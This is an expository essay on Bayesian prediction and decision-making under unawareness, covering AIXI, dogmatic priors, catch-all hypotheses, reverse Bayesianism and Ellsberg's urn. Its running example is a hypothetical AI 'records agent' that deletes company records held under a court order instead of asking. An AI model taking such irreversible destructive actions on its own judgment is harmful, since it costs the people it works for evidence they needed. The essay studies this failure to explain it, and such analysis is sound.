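The statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that a suitable prior leads to good predictions about the whole future, not just the next symbol. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* gives the theorem and a proof. Let Q be the true distribution and P the agent's. If every event with positive probability under Q also has positive probability under P, a condition called absolute continuity, then the forecasts merge with Q-probability one. This means that the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any future event shrinks to zero as observations come in.

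A prior with a grain of truth always meets the condition, because ξ(x) is at least w(μ)μ(x). *Discrete MDL Predicts in Total Variation* (2009) stresses that the theorem requires little else. The observations don't have to be independent, and the process doesn't have to be stable over time.

*Merging and testing opinions* (2014) proves that the condition is also close to necessary. In the worst case, the difference between the two forecasts stays at 1 forever. But an agent can predict well without merging in this strong sense. An agent with a smooth prior over a coin's bias gives probability zero to each exact value, so the theorem does not apply. The agent still learns the bias. In a simulation with a bias of 0.65, QuantEcon starts one agent with a probability of 0.11 for heads and another with 0.89. After 600 tosses, both agents' probabilities are close to 0.65, and the distance between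 their forecasts of the whole future has fallen from 0.99 to 0.23.

An agent cannot use the theorem to check whether its prior contains a grain of truth. *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (2023) notes that, on the Bayesian interpretation, the theorem describes only what a forecaster believes will happen. An agent that treats its own distribution as the true one will expect others with broad enough priors to eventually agree with it, whether or not it is right.

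### Good predictions and bad actions

In 2000 Marcus Hutter extended Solomonoff's mixture to an agent called AIXI. At each step AIXI takes an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. Its hypotheses are computable environments that respond to actions. It follows the policy with the highest expected total reward under the mixture, with later rewards counting for less.

AIXI learns to predict the results of the actions it takes, but it may never learn what other actions would have led to. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how much harm this can do. For any computable policy, they define a "hell" environment that behaves exactly like the original mixture of environments as long as the agent follows the policy. After the first departure, it gives a reward of 0 forever. Their new mixture puts weight 1/2 on hell and ε/2 on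 the original mixture, where ε is a small positive number, so every computable environment still has positive weight.

While the agent follows the policy, hell and the original mixture make identical predictions, so no observation can shift weight from one to the other. With ε = 0.01, hell keeps about 99% of the weight throughout. Departing from the policy would earn nothing in hell and at most 1 otherwise, so its expected value is below 0.01. AIXI therefore follows the policy as long as it expects to earn more than 0.01 by doing so.

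Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior. In one of their examples, AIXI earns 1 for each bit of a sequence it guesses correctly, but the policy its prior favours gets only every third bit right. AIXI then earns 1/3 per bit on average, while random guessing would earn 1/2. Its forecasts don't help it do better, because it learns to expect 1/3 and gets 1/3. A dogmatic prior could equally make the records agent ask about every deletion, or never ask.

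The dogmatic mixture predicts almost as well as the original. It gives every string at least 0.005 times the original probability, so its total log loss is less than eight bits higher. But the same change to the prior can make an agent perform worse than one that acts at random.

It is hard to rule out such a prior on the grounds that it is unnatural. Leike and Hutter agree that it is, but they report that an attempt to define a natural universal machine failed. Requiring the prior to be simple relative to some reference machine doesn't solve the problem, because someone still has to choose the machine. In some settings, though, dogmatism does no lasting harm. If AIXI maximizes only its next reward, the threat of hell cannot stop it from predicting sequences well. A Bayesian agent also learns to act optimally in a class of environments where it can always return to any earlier state, provided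 that its planning horizon keeps growing.

Another remedy is to make the agent explore more than is optimal under its prior. An agent called BayesExp does this, and its average performance approaches the optimum whatever universal prior it starts with. But it must take exploratory actions that it predicts are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous, which makes it a poor choice where mistakes are irreversible.

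### A world that contains the agent

AIXI also treats itself as outside its world. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares it to a person playing a video game, who sees the screen and presses the buttons but does not expect to be inside the game. A real AI system runs on hardware that is part of the world, and people and other programs react to it.

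AIXI has no hypothesis that exactly fits a world containing AIXI itself, because its own choices are harder to compute than any environment in its class. An agent with limited computing power has a similar problem. If it runs all its hypotheses to compare them, it does more computation than any one of them requires. A world that contains the agent requires at least as much computation as the agent does, so it cannot be one of those hypotheses. The agent may still have a useful rough model of itself, but it loses the guarantees that come with a grain of truth, which means having the true world among its hypotheses.

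Other agents cause the same difficulty. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 that players in a repeated game can learn to predict one another if each player's prior gives some weight to the strategies the others actually use. The grain-of-truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best strategies for players who don't know which strategies in that class the others are using.

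The game of matching pennies shows why this is hard. Two players each choose a side of a coin, and one wins if the sides match while the other wins if they differ, so a predictable player can expect to lose. Both should randomise, but a player who maximises expected utility has a reason to do so only if the two sides look exactly equally good. Dean Foster and Peyton Young showed that when small random amounts are added to the payoffs, exact ties almost never occur, so the players do not randomise. If they also learned to predict each other, at least one of them would be passing up a sure win.

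*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) solves the problem for a class that includes every computable strategy. Programs in this class can consult a "reflective oracle", which answers questions about how programs will behave, including programs that consult the oracle. Its answers are consistent with one another and can make the two sides of the penny exactly equally attractive. Foster and Young's result does not apply here because the class is countable and does not allow arbitrary real-valued changes to the payoffs.

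*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) also uses reflective oracles, for agents that predict their own actions as well as their percepts. Their hypotheses describe whole universes that include the agent. So self-reference alone does not rule out a grain of truth. But a program can only approximate a reflective oracle through a series of guesses that are eventually right, without knowing how close it has come. This is not much use to an agent that has to act by a deadline. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning with credal sets, instead drops the assumption that some hypothesis describes the world completely.

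In their paper on embeddedness, Wyeth and Hutter also examine a more direct repair, which uses Solomonoff's mixture to predict actions and percepts together. This can fail even in an environment that returns each action as the next percept. For some sequences of actions, the mixture's probability for the correct percepts tends to zero. They do not know whether an agent using this mixture would ever choose such a sequence. They also show that rescaling the mixture's probabilities to add up to 1 lets it learn any deterministic environment.

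### Probability that the mixture leaves unassigned

The probabilities need rescaling because some programs print a few symbols and then run for ever without printing another. Such a program makes no prediction about the next symbol. No general method can remove all of them, since it would have to solve the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether an arbitrary program ever stops. As a result, the mixture's probabilities for the next symbol add up to less than 1. Theorists call a distribution of this kind a semimeasure and the shortfall its semimeasure loss:

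L(x) = ν(x) − Σ ν(xa),

where the sum runs over every possible next symbol a.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, give a simple example with two symbols, 0 and 1. The predictor gives each a probability of 1/4 of coming first, which leaves 1/2 unassigned. One interpretation is that the sequence has a 1/2 chance of ending before it starts, which for an agent amounts to death because all percepts end. Alternatively, one can treat the gap as a defect and rescale the two probabilities to 1/2 each.

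Wyeth and Hutter propose a third reading, in which the missing 1/2 represents total ignorance. Any part of it might belong to either symbol, so the probability of 0 could be anything from 1/4 to 3/4, and the same goes for 1. The predictor's belief is then a credal set containing every distribution that gives each symbol at least 1/4.

How an agent interprets missing probability can change what it should do. In another of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, a safe action gives a reward of 1 at every step and a risky action gives 2. Each time the agent takes the risky action, half of the remaining probability goes missing before the reward arrives. Rewards are discounted by 1/2 at the first step, 1/4 at the second, and so on, so always taking the safe action has a value of 1 under every interpretation. The value of always taking the risky action depends on what the agent assumes about the missing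 probability.

| Reading of the missing probability | Assumed reward per step where probability is missing | Value of always taking the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 0 | 2/3 |
| Ignorance, with the worst case assumed | 1 | 4/3 |
| Defect, rescaled away | 2 | 2 |

The agent should play safe under the death reading and take the risk under the other two. The middle row uses 1 because rewards in this environment are never lower than that. When the lowest possible reward is 0, the death and worst-case ignorance readings give the same values.

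If missing probability is read as the chance of death, adding a constant to every reward can change what an agent prefers, which it normally would not. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) point out in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that missing probability always counts as a reward of 0. An agent that knows its environment will therefore avoid certain death if its rewards run from 0 to 1, and seek it if they run from −1 to 0. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that missing probability tends to match the real chance of death. They also caution that their own proposal, to read it as ignorance, does not by itself justify assuming the worst.

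Another result from Martin and colleagues makes the ignorance reading less useful for unfamiliar situations. They prove that AIXI's estimate of its risk of death, along the path it actually follows, tends to zero whatever the true risk is. On the ignorance reading, this estimate is the width of the agent's probability intervals, so the intervals tend to narrow as experience accumulates, whether or not the next situation resembles the earlier ones. After enough environments full of copies, a records agent that relied on semimeasure loss would have an almost precise credence in its next observation, whether it was working on a copy or a live system. The loss reflects the weight of programs that may have stalled, which has no obvious connection with how new a situation is.

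### Checking and enlarging the model

A Bayesian can reply that statisticians compare a model's predictions with the data and enlarge the model if the two disagree. This works well for the doubling coin. After 1,023 tosses, the fixed-bias model gives ten heads in a row a probability of about 1 in 54,000. The next run begins with ten heads, so a sensible check would reject the model within the first 1% of that run. The agent could then add hypotheses about run lengths, and the doubling rule is easy to find.

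*Convergence of opinions* (Vovk, 2023) gives this reply some general support. It proves that if two forecasters keep issuing probabilities for the whole future, either their forecasts converge or at least one forecaster ends up discredited. A bad model therefore cannot disagree with a good one forever without being discredited.

However, a check can only find errors that affect the data. A model in which all records are copies passes every check in training. It may fail its first check on a live system, but by then the agent has already deleted the files. Vovk's theorem does not guarantee that a check will find the error sooner. An agent with a dogmatic prior can pass every check even in deployment, because its forecasts about the actions it takes are correct and its errors concern actions it never takes.

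Enlarging the model is also a problem because conditioning only moves credence between hypotheses the agent already has. It cannot determine which hypotheses to add or how much weight to give them. If the developers program a fixed procedure for this in advance, the agent that follows it is a computable predictor, and Solomonoff's mixture already predicts almost as well as any computable predictor. The procedure may greatly help an agent that cannot compute the mixture, but it does not remove the mixture's weaknesses in choosing actions.

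Without such a procedure, the agent needs another source of new hypotheses, and a failed check does not provide one. Ten unexpected heads are good evidence against a fixed bias of 2/3 towards tails, but they are compatible with doubling runs, a swapped coin, a faulty sensor and many other explanations that the agent cannot express.

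## How can an agent allow for possibilities it cannot describe?

Suppose the records agent has a credence of 0.99 in F and 0.01 in N. The company's records are copies, as they were in training, but a court has ordered the company to keep them as evidence. The agent has no concept of a court order and treats every copy as safe to delete, so it deletes the records. The company may suffer more than it would have from losing live records.

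The agent satisfied regularity, since both hypotheses on its list had positive probability. But those two credences added up to 1, which left no probability for a case that wasn't on the list. Lowering its credence in F would only have raised its credence in N, and N is false. The agent would have asked if its credence in N had been above 0.04, but clear evidence that the records were copies would have stopped it from asking.

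### The catch-all hypothesis

An agent can add "something I have not thought of" to its list of hypotheses. Philosophers call this the catch-all hypothesis. Savage suggested it in a 1962 exchange with the statistician George Barnard, which the blog post *G.A. Barnard* (2017) reproduces. Barnard had said that nobody can list every hypothesis that might explain the data, and Savage replied that "something else" completes any list. Barnard then asked for the probability that a penny comes up heads given "something else", a hypothesis too vague to determine that probability.

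An agent cannot work out how much evidence should raise or lower its credence in a possibility it cannot describe, because such a possibility makes no definite prediction to compare with the evidence.

In an example from Wenmackers and Romeijn, a food inspector tests five dishes for salmonella, and all five are positive. The inspector has considered only two hypotheses. Either the kitchen takes the required precautions and each dish has a 1% chance of infection, or it does not and the chance is 20%. Five positives have a probability of 10^−10 if the kitchen is careful and 0.00032 if it is careless. An inspector who initially thought the two hypotheses equally likely should now be more than 99.9999% sure that the kitchen is careless.

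Suppose the inspector had given the catch-all a prior of 0.01 and split the rest equally. If five positives were impossible under the catch-all, its probability would fall to zero. If they were certain, it would rise to about 0.98. To choose a figure in between, the inspector would have to think of something specific, such as contaminated test strips. Contamination would make every test positive, so its probability would rise to about 0.86 even from a prior of 0.001.

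Wenmackers and Romeijn represent the catch-all's prior and its predictions by symbols without numerical values. They credit Shimony with advising, in 1970, against giving the catch-all a numerical prior. The unknown terms cancel when the inspector compares two explicit hypotheses, so carelessness is still over three million times as probable as proper precautions. Salmon, in *Rationality and Objectivity in Science or Tom Kuhn Meets Tom Bayes*, also recommends comparing explicit rivals by the ratio of their probabilities. He considers the probability of the evidence under the catch-all completely intractable, because the catch-all includes theories nobody has invented yet, and estimating it would mean guessing the future history of science.

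The records agent needs more than ratios of probabilities, though these may be enough for a scientist choosing between two theories. F could be 99 times as probable as N whether its credence is 0.99 or only 0.5. In the exchange with Barnard, Lindley was content with probabilities conditional on the list being complete, and the statistician I. J. Good suggested making a conditional bet, in which the stake is returned if the condition fails. The agent would not get the records back if its list turned out to be incomplete.

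It is also unclear whether a catch-all means anything to the agent that holds it. Steele and Stefánsson point out in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* that "none of the above" seems to presuppose a full set of possibilities from which the listed ones are removed, and the agent has no access to such a set. They concede that people have credences in many propositions they understand only vaguely, but they see no reason why rationality should require a catch-all.

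A catch-all entry would at least let the records agent assign some credence to possibilities other than F and N. But the agent could not use it to decide whether to delete or ask, because the entry has no payoffs.

### Making room for a discovery

Suppose somebody now tells the agent about court orders. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2010) proposes that when an agent discovers a new possibility, it should reduce the probabilities of the old ones in proportion, so that the ratios between them stay the same. For example, an agent with a credence of 0.75 in A and 0.25 in B has odds of 3 to 1. If it discovers C and gives it a probability of 0.2, that leaves 0.8 for the other two. A gets 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6 and B gets 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2, so the odds are still 3 to 1. The rule is called reverse Bayesianism because if the agent later learned that C was false, conditioning would return its credences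 to 0.75 and 0.25.

Karni and Vierø derive the rule from axioms about choice. Roughly, a discovery should not change what the agent prefers when it considers only the old possibilities. The rule also applies to possibilities that the agent could already describe but had given zero probability. For example, French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, and the mosquitoes that carried yellow fever bred in the water. The doctors knew about the water and the disease but did not conceive of a link between them. Discovering the link moves probability to events that had none, which conditioning cannot do.

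The rule doesn't justify giving C a probability of 0.2. If that probability comes out of a catch-all, as Wenmackers and Romeijn suggest, later discoveries might get smaller and smaller shares. The philosopher John Earman raised this worry, and one way to avoid it is to leave the size of the catch-all unspecified. Shimony, in *Vindication*, defends a "tempering condition", which requires that a seriously proposed hypothesis get a high enough prior to have a chance of acceptance by the end of an investigation. One rough test of a serious proposal is whether it arose in circumstances that have led to good guesses before. A warning from the company's lawyer would pass this test. But a prior high enough for the hypothesis to be accepted eventually might be too low to stop a deletion now.

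Steele and Stefánsson object that a discovery can favour one of the old possibilities over another. In one of their examples, someone's partner claims to be working late but is seen entering a close friend's house. The natural conclusion is an affair. Then another friend suggests that the two may be planning a surprise birthday party. An affair now seems less likely relative to an innocent friendship, so the ratio between the probabilities of two old possibilities has changed, and the change is not irrational.

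Suppose the records agent had similarly noticed a folder labelled "legal hold" without knowing what the label meant, and then learns that a legal hold is an instruction to preserve evidence. If such folders are 25 times as common on live systems as on copied ones, the label is as strong a sign as a recent edit. Leaving aside the new possibility itself, N should again rise from 0.01 to about 0.20, even though the agent has only come to understand a label it had already seen.

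A defender of the rule can say that the agent first makes room for legal holds without changing any ratios, then learns from the folder. Steele and Stefánsson find this division artificial because, in their examples, the agent seems to learn from nothing in the second step. The division seems more natural here, since the agent has a folder to learn from. Whether there are two steps or one, an agent that only rescaled its old credences would miss the evidence. Steele and Stefánsson accept that the ratio between two credences should stay the same when the discovery is irrelevant to comparing them, and it seems right to limit the rule to those cases.

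The result also depends on how the agent fits the discovery into its old description. If C is an alternative to both A and B, the new values are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. If C is a special case of what the agent used to call A, the two split the old 0.75, so A gets 0.55, C gets 0.2, and B stays at 0.25. Copies under a court order could be classified either way, since they are a kind of copy but don't belong with copies that are safe to delete. In *Awareness revision and belief extension*, Roussos (2024) responds to the philosopher Anna Mahtani's counterexamples by treating the revision of the agent's description as a separate stage, which theorists must understand before they can state a rule for extending the agent's beliefs.

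None of this protects the records if nobody mentions the court order before the agent acts.

### Estimating the chance of something new

The agent might still estimate how often it meets something new. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed a simple method for this, which Good published in 1953. It divides the number of kinds of thing that have appeared exactly once by the total number of observations. If an agent has had 1,000 deployments, and 20 kinds of context occurred exactly once, the chance that the next context is of an unseen kind is about 2%.

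This works because a deployment picked at random from the 1,000 has a 20/1,000 chance of being the only one of its kind, and so of being unlike any of the other 999. If the next deployment comes from the same source, its kind should be new to the agent about as often.

This avoids part of the difficulty with the catch-all, because the agent only needs to know that the new kind differs from every kind seen so far. Steele and Stefánsson mention related work by Sandy Zabell, in which the hypotheses are abstract enough to cover whatever the agent observes.

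However, the method assumes that past and future contexts come from the same source, which is false if the environment changes. If developers built all the training environments, the number of kinds seen only once can be used to estimate how often another environment by the same developers would be new. It is little help in predicting encounters with a company under a court order. The estimate also depends on how the agent sorts contexts. If it sorts 10,000 training environments only by whether the records are copies or live, and all of them fall into one kind, it estimates the chance of novelty at zero. If it sorts them by filing scheme, it may get 2%, but that is only the chance of an unfamiliar filing scheme. An agent with no concept of a legal hold would not recognize one as a new kind of context.

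Suppose the 2% for unlisted cases is right anyway, and N has 1% of the remaining 98%. F then has a credence of 0.9702 and N has 0.0098. Deleting is 4 points better than asking under F and 96 points worse under N, so these two cases give it an expected advantage of 0.9702 × 4 − 0.0098 × 96, or 2.94 points. Asking is therefore the better choice if deleting is on average more than 2.94/0.02 = 147 points worse in the unlisted cases. Destroying evidence might easily be that bad, but the 2% estimate doesn't measure the size of the loss.

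Karni and Vierø's later paper, *Awareness of Unawareness* (2014), gives the unknown a utility as well as a probability. In its example, each of two medications can succeed, fail or have a consequence that nobody can yet describe, so only four of the nine possible combinations are fully describable. A person who fears the unknown gives it a low utility and acts prudently, while someone who finds it exciting may be bolder. The model also allows a discovery to increase the agent's sense of ignorance. Finding the structure of DNA raised new questions, for example, whereas finding unknown regions of the Earth left fewer to explore.

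The records agent would ask if it assigned a low enough utility to the unknown. But Karni and Vierø infer this utility from choices a person already makes. The inferred utility describes that person's attitude to the unknown and doesn't show which attitude is correct, so the developers would still have to choose the number.

### Rough descriptions and ranges of value

A single probability for the unknown may be too precise. Karni and Vierø report Asen Kochov's result that a decision maker who knows its picture of the world is incomplete has a set of priors, which it updates as the picture becomes more precise. Anthony DiGiovanni, writing about altruistic decisions under unawareness, applies a similar idea to hypotheses too coarse to have a definite value.

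The hypothesis "something else" covers many different futures, and so does "a misaligned AI takes over". In DiGiovanni's procedure, the evaluator lists more specific versions of each hypothesis, as rough stand-ins for possible worlds, and gives each version a value. The evaluator then considers every reasonable way of distributing probability among these versions. Each distribution gives an option its own expected value, so the option has a set of expected values. Under the maximality rule, one option is better than another only if it has the higher expected value for every distribution.

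Suppose the unlisted 2% could be either a court order, under which deleting is 500 points worse than asking, or a privacy deadline that expires today, under which deleting is 100 points better. If the court order accounts for anywhere from 20% to 60% of that 2%, the overall advantage of deleting ranges from about +2.5 points to −2.3, so neither option is better across the whole range. An agent without the concept of a court order could not have written this list, although its developers might have.

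DiGiovanni thinks that people's lists are also biased samples, because people tend to think of possibilities that interest them or that their friends discuss. It is hard to know which way this skews the overall assessment. DiGiovanni concludes that when the goal is to improve the whole future of the universe, the sets of values are so wide that no strategy is better than another on those grounds. Everyday choices, such as whether to eat a sandwich, are different. People understand sandwiches and have eaten many of them, so they can ignore the chance that some unimagined mechanism will make the next one fatal.

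The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill were more optimistic in 2021, doubting that any reasonable set of probabilities includes one on which efforts to reduce AI risk save as few as 0.001 lives per $100. DiGiovanni quotes them and argues that they understate how easily such efforts could backfire. One critic replies that DiGiovanni exaggerates how imprecise beliefs must be, and compares the problem to judging by hand which of two nearly identical objects is heavier. Any guess would feel arbitrary, but the masses are still comparable, and a good enough scale would show which is greater. DiGiovanni answers that someone without a scale still has no basis for a comparison, and that deciding to look for more evidence is also a choice with unknown consequences.

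The critic's reply seems stronger for the records agent than for somebody trying to improve the distant future, because the agent's task is local and a person at the company can probably tell it what it needs to know, with a delay penalty of 4 points. But a familiar type of task in an unfamiliar company is less safe than the sandwich example, and the agent has to ask a broad enough question. The truthful answer to "Are these records live?" is no, but a person asked "Is there any reason to keep these records?" could mention the court order, even though the agent has no concept of one.

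## What information does a single probability leave out?

Suppose the records agent has settled on a credence of 0.03 in N, so it deletes the records. That figure might come from three live systems among a hundred similar ones, a guess, or a compromise between two advisers' estimates of 0.001 and 0.059. The agent makes the same choice in all three cases. Critics of precise credences think that a rational agent should sometimes treat such cases differently, and that a single number cannot represent the difference. Defenders usually reply that the agent's precise credences about many other things may contain the missing information.

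### The amount of evidence

If a procedure has worked 5 times in 10 trials, 1/2 is a reasonable credence that it will work next time. The same credence is reasonable after 500 successes in 1,000 trials, so the probability alone doesn't show how much evidence supports it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) traces this worry to John Maynard Keynes, who wrote in 1921 that new evidence can raise or lower a probability but always adds to its "weight". The philosopher James M. Joyce distinguishes the weight of evidence from its balance, which is the direction in which it points. The two records of trials have the same balance, but the longer one has much more weight.

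An agent can track the weight of its evidence with a second-order distribution, which assigns probabilities to the possible values of an unknown chance. Suppose it starts with a uniform distribution over the success rate, as Laplace's rule does. After 5 successes in 10 trials, its distribution has a standard deviation of about 0.14. After 500 in 1,000, the standard deviation is about 0.016. One more success raises its credence that the next trial will succeed from 0.5 to 0.538 in the first case, but only to 0.5005 in the second. Skyrms calls this resistance to new evidence "resiliency".

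The second-order distribution also affects how much learning more is worth to an agent. Suppose an agent can bet one point at even odds on either outcome of a later trial, and can watch ten more trials first. Watching is worth about 0.15 points to the agent with the short record and about 0.0024 points to the agent with the long one. A precise agent therefore has good reason to investigate when it has little evidence.

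However, if the agent has to bet now, resiliency gives it no reason to prefer a bet on the well-tested procedure, because both bets have the same expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a theory could favor bets with more resilient probabilities, but that it would then depart from orthodox expected utility as much as the imprecise theories do.

The agent also needs a starting distribution over the success rate, and the choice matters when there is little data. After 24 copied systems, Laplace's rule gave an N of 1/26, or 0.038, and the agent deleted the records. With a starting distribution slightly more concentrated around 1/2, equivalent to having already seen one copied system and one live one, N is 2/28, or 0.071, and the agent asks instead.

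A second-order distribution seems to measure the weight of evidence better than the width of a range of probabilities, which the statistician Peter Walley tentatively suggested using. If two equally reliable witnesses disagree about which way a coin is biased, the range may be wide even though the agent has plenty of evidence.

### Ellsberg's urn

In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, the economist Ellsberg (1961) argued that many reasonable people do not want to follow Savage's axioms when they know too little about the odds. One example uses the 90-ball urn described earlier, with its 30 red balls and unknown mix of black and yellow. Ellsberg asks the reader to choose between bets I and II on a ball drawn at random, and then between bets III and IV.

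| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| II | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| III | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| IV | $0 | $100 | $100 |

People most often preferred bet I to bet II and bet IV to bet III. The bets they preferred have known chances of winning, 1/3 for I and 2/3 for IV.

No probabilities fit these choices. All four bets have the same two prizes, so anyone who maximises expected utility and prefers the larger prize will pick whichever bet is likelier to win. Let r, b and y be the probabilities of red, black and yellow. Preferring I to II requires r > b, but preferring IV to III requires b + y > r + y, which means b > r.

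The choices also violate Savage's sure-thing principle, according to which a payoff that two options share should not affect the choice between them. Bets I and II both pay nothing on yellow, while III and IV both pay $100. If yellow is ignored, choosing between III and IV is the same as choosing between I and II.

A second-order distribution cannot explain the common choices of I and IV on its own, because any distribution over the contents of the urn averages out to a single probability of drawing black, and no such probability fits both choices. If the agent thinks every number of black balls from 0 to 60 is equally likely, the average is 30, so b is 1/3 and the agent is indifferent in both choices. If it thinks black balls are probably scarce, it prefers I to II and III to IV.

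The second-order distribution can account for the choices if the agent also uses a different rule for choosing. In the smooth-ambiguity model, which Formenti describes, the agent calculates an option's expected utility under each candidate probability, applies a function φ to each result, and then averages. Suppose that winning is worth 1 and losing 0, φ is the square root, and the agent thinks the 60 balls are equally likely to be all black or all yellow. Bet I scores √(1/3), or 0.58. Bet II has an expected utility of 2/3 or 0, so it scores half of √(2/3), or 0.41. III scores 0.79 and IV scores 0.82, which reproduces the common pattern. A spread between good and bad cases lowers the score because the square root flattens out. If φ were a straight line, the model would reduce to expected utility.

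The urn example proves that precise probabilities and expected utility cannot together produce the common choices. A theorist who wants to allow those choices can give up either one, so the example does not prove that an agent needs a set of probabilities.

Whether a rational agent should choose this way is a separate question. Ellsberg reports that several sophisticated people, including Savage when Ellsberg last tested him, stuck to their choices after thinking through the conflict with the axioms. He thought this was because people respond both to what their information makes likely and to its quality, which includes how much they have, whether it is reliable and whether the sources agree. On this view, people cannot simply put these judgments of quality into the probabilities, because they have already used everything they know to estimate those. They act as if bad outcomes were somewhat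 more likely than their best estimates, without expecting the worst.

### Experiments on people

Ellsberg's reports were informal, but many researchers have since run controlled experiments. *Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) analyses data that David Ahn and colleagues published in 2014. Each of 154 subjects divided a budget among three assets 50 times, with prices that varied at random. One asset paid out with a known probability of 1/3. The other two had unknown probabilities that added up to 2/3. Subjects could avoid the ambiguity by holding equal amounts of those two assets, since it would then make no difference which of them paid out. For comparison, another 168 people made the same kind of choices knowing that all three probabilities were 1/3.

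Dembo and colleagues scored how closely each person's choices fitted various theories. A score of 0.9 means, roughly, that the choices fit the theory if we allow that the person wasted up to 10% of each budget. None of the 154 subjects fitted expected utility perfectly, but their scores for it were statistically indistinguishable from those of people who knew all the probabilities. Ambiguity therefore did not make choices noticeably less consistent with the theory.

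It did make room for other theories. The table gives the share of the 154 subjects who scored above 0.9.

| What the theory requires | Share scoring above 0.9 |
|---|---|
| Expected utility, with a probability of 1/3 for each asset | 28.6% |
| Only that better chances of higher payoffs are preferable, with a probability of 1/3 for each asset | 44.8% |
| The same, but the split between the two unknown probabilities may vary from choice to choice | 68.2% |

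The last row covers the standard models of ambiguity aversion. A looser theory always fits more people, so the researchers also simulated subjects who departed at random from the theory in the middle row. The looser models improved the fit less for the simulated subjects than for the real ones, which suggests that many real subjects were responding to ambiguity. A different single prior would not have closed the gap either, since equal probabilities were already about the best fit.

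The average aversion was mild. One model the researchers fitted puts a weight α on the worse of the two ambiguous payoffs, and an α of 1/2 amounts to expected utility. The best-fitting values clustered just above 1/2, and nearly all were below 0.65. Compared with the theories in the middle row of the table, this model fitted 66 subjects better and 69 worse, and tied for the other 19. A single probability therefore describes many people reasonably well even when the experimenter withholds the odds.

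### Is ambiguity aversion a mistake?

In *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) think that Ellsberg's subjects were misapplying a sensible habit. Outside the laboratory, people who offer a bet often know more than the person they offer it to, or can change the odds, so it is wise to be suspicious when buying a used car or betting on a horse. Al-Najjar and Weinstein suggest that subjects remain suspicious even in experiments where nobody can manipulate the urn.

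In a 2007 experiment by Yoram Halevy, about 80% of subjects were averse to ambiguity. Halevy also tested whether subjects treated a two-stage lottery with known odds as equivalent to a single lottery with the same overall chances. Of those who did, 96% were indifferent to ambiguity, while 95% of those who did not were averse to it. The correlation fits the idea that ambiguity aversion is a kind of error, although it does not show which error.

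Al-Najjar and Weinstein also object that ambiguity aversion can make people avoid free information. Suppose someone judges each of Ellsberg's bets by its lowest possible chance of winning, and so prefers bet IV (2/3) to bet III (1/3). Now suppose this person will learn whether the ball is yellow before making a final choice. If it is yellow, both bets win. If it is not, III wins only on red, which has a chance between 1/3 and 1, and IV wins only on black, which has a chance between 0 and 2/3, so this person now prefers III. Looking before choosing therefore amounts to taking bet III, so someone who prefers IV at the start and foresees the switch would rather not look.

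This is a good objection to that way of choosing, but it doesn't show that precise beliefs are always justified. Formenti considers Ellsberg's choices reasonable, at least when the stakes are high. Dembo and colleagues' findings don't settle the matter, since people can apply a mistaken habit consistently. The experiments are also only weak evidence about how an artificial agent should choose.

The explanation does help to separate caution about being deceived from a general dislike of ambiguity. If a stranger assures the records agent that the system holds only copies, the stranger may be lying. An agent with precise probabilities can assign a probability to that possibility and act on it, even if it doesn't dislike ambiguity.

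### Ignorance and description

Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides of up to 1 metre, and an agent knows nothing else about their sizes. How likely is it that the next cube has a side of at most half a metre? If the agent spreads its credence evenly over the possible lengths, the answer is 1/2. But a side of at most half a metre is equivalent to a face area of at most 1/4 of a square metre, and to a volume of at most 1/8 of a cubic metre. Spreading credence evenly over areas therefore gives 1/4, and spreading it evenly over volumes gives 1/8. The agent is equally ignorant of all three quantities and has no obvious reason to spread its credence evenly over one rather than another.

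The problem also arises in science. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions two quantities in climate models, the time that ice stays in a cloud and the rate at which it falls. The two are inversely related, so spreading probability evenly over one spreads it unevenly over the other. If the time is between 1 and 2 units, the chance that it is at most 1.5 is 1/2 if probability is spread evenly over times and 2/3 if it is spread evenly over rates.

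The records agent has the same difficulty, because its decision depends on how finely it divides the safe cases. When it split its probability evenly between F and N, N got 1/2, and the agent asked. If it instead distinguishes 25 kinds of copy and treats live records as a 26th case, an even split gives N only 1/26, and the agent deletes the records.

The best defence of using a single probability is to look for more evidence. If the agent learns that a machine chooses each cube's side length at random, it should spread its probability evenly over lengths. The philosopher Jon Williamson similarly argues that an agent's language already reflects some of its evidence, since people tend to develop terms for distinctions that matter. That may be true of lengths and volumes, but it is less convincing in Adam Elga's example, in which a stranger takes a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a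 travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. It is hard to believe that our vocabulary determines how likely the next object is to be toothpaste.

A mathematician might instead look for a distribution that treats length, area and volume alike. Spreading credence evenly over the logarithm of the length does this, because it also spreads credence evenly over the logarithms of the area and volume. But the logarithm of a length between 0 and 1 has no lower limit, so the total probability cannot be 1 unless the agent assumes a smallest cube. The chance that the side is at most half a metre is about 0.85 if the smallest possible side is 1 centimetre, and 0.5 if it is 25 centimetres.

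Averaging over the descriptions doesn't help either. Equal weights on length, area and volume give about 0.29, but the agent had no better reason to choose those weights than to choose length alone. A credal set can contain all the rival distributions without weighting them. If it contains every distribution over sizes, the probability that the side is at most half a metre ranges from 0 to 1 under any description. That range represents complete ignorance accurately but isn't very useful. A set containing only the uniform distributions over length, area and volume gives a narrower range, from 1/8 to 1/2, but that range depends on which descriptions the agent thought of.

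### Undecided or indifferent

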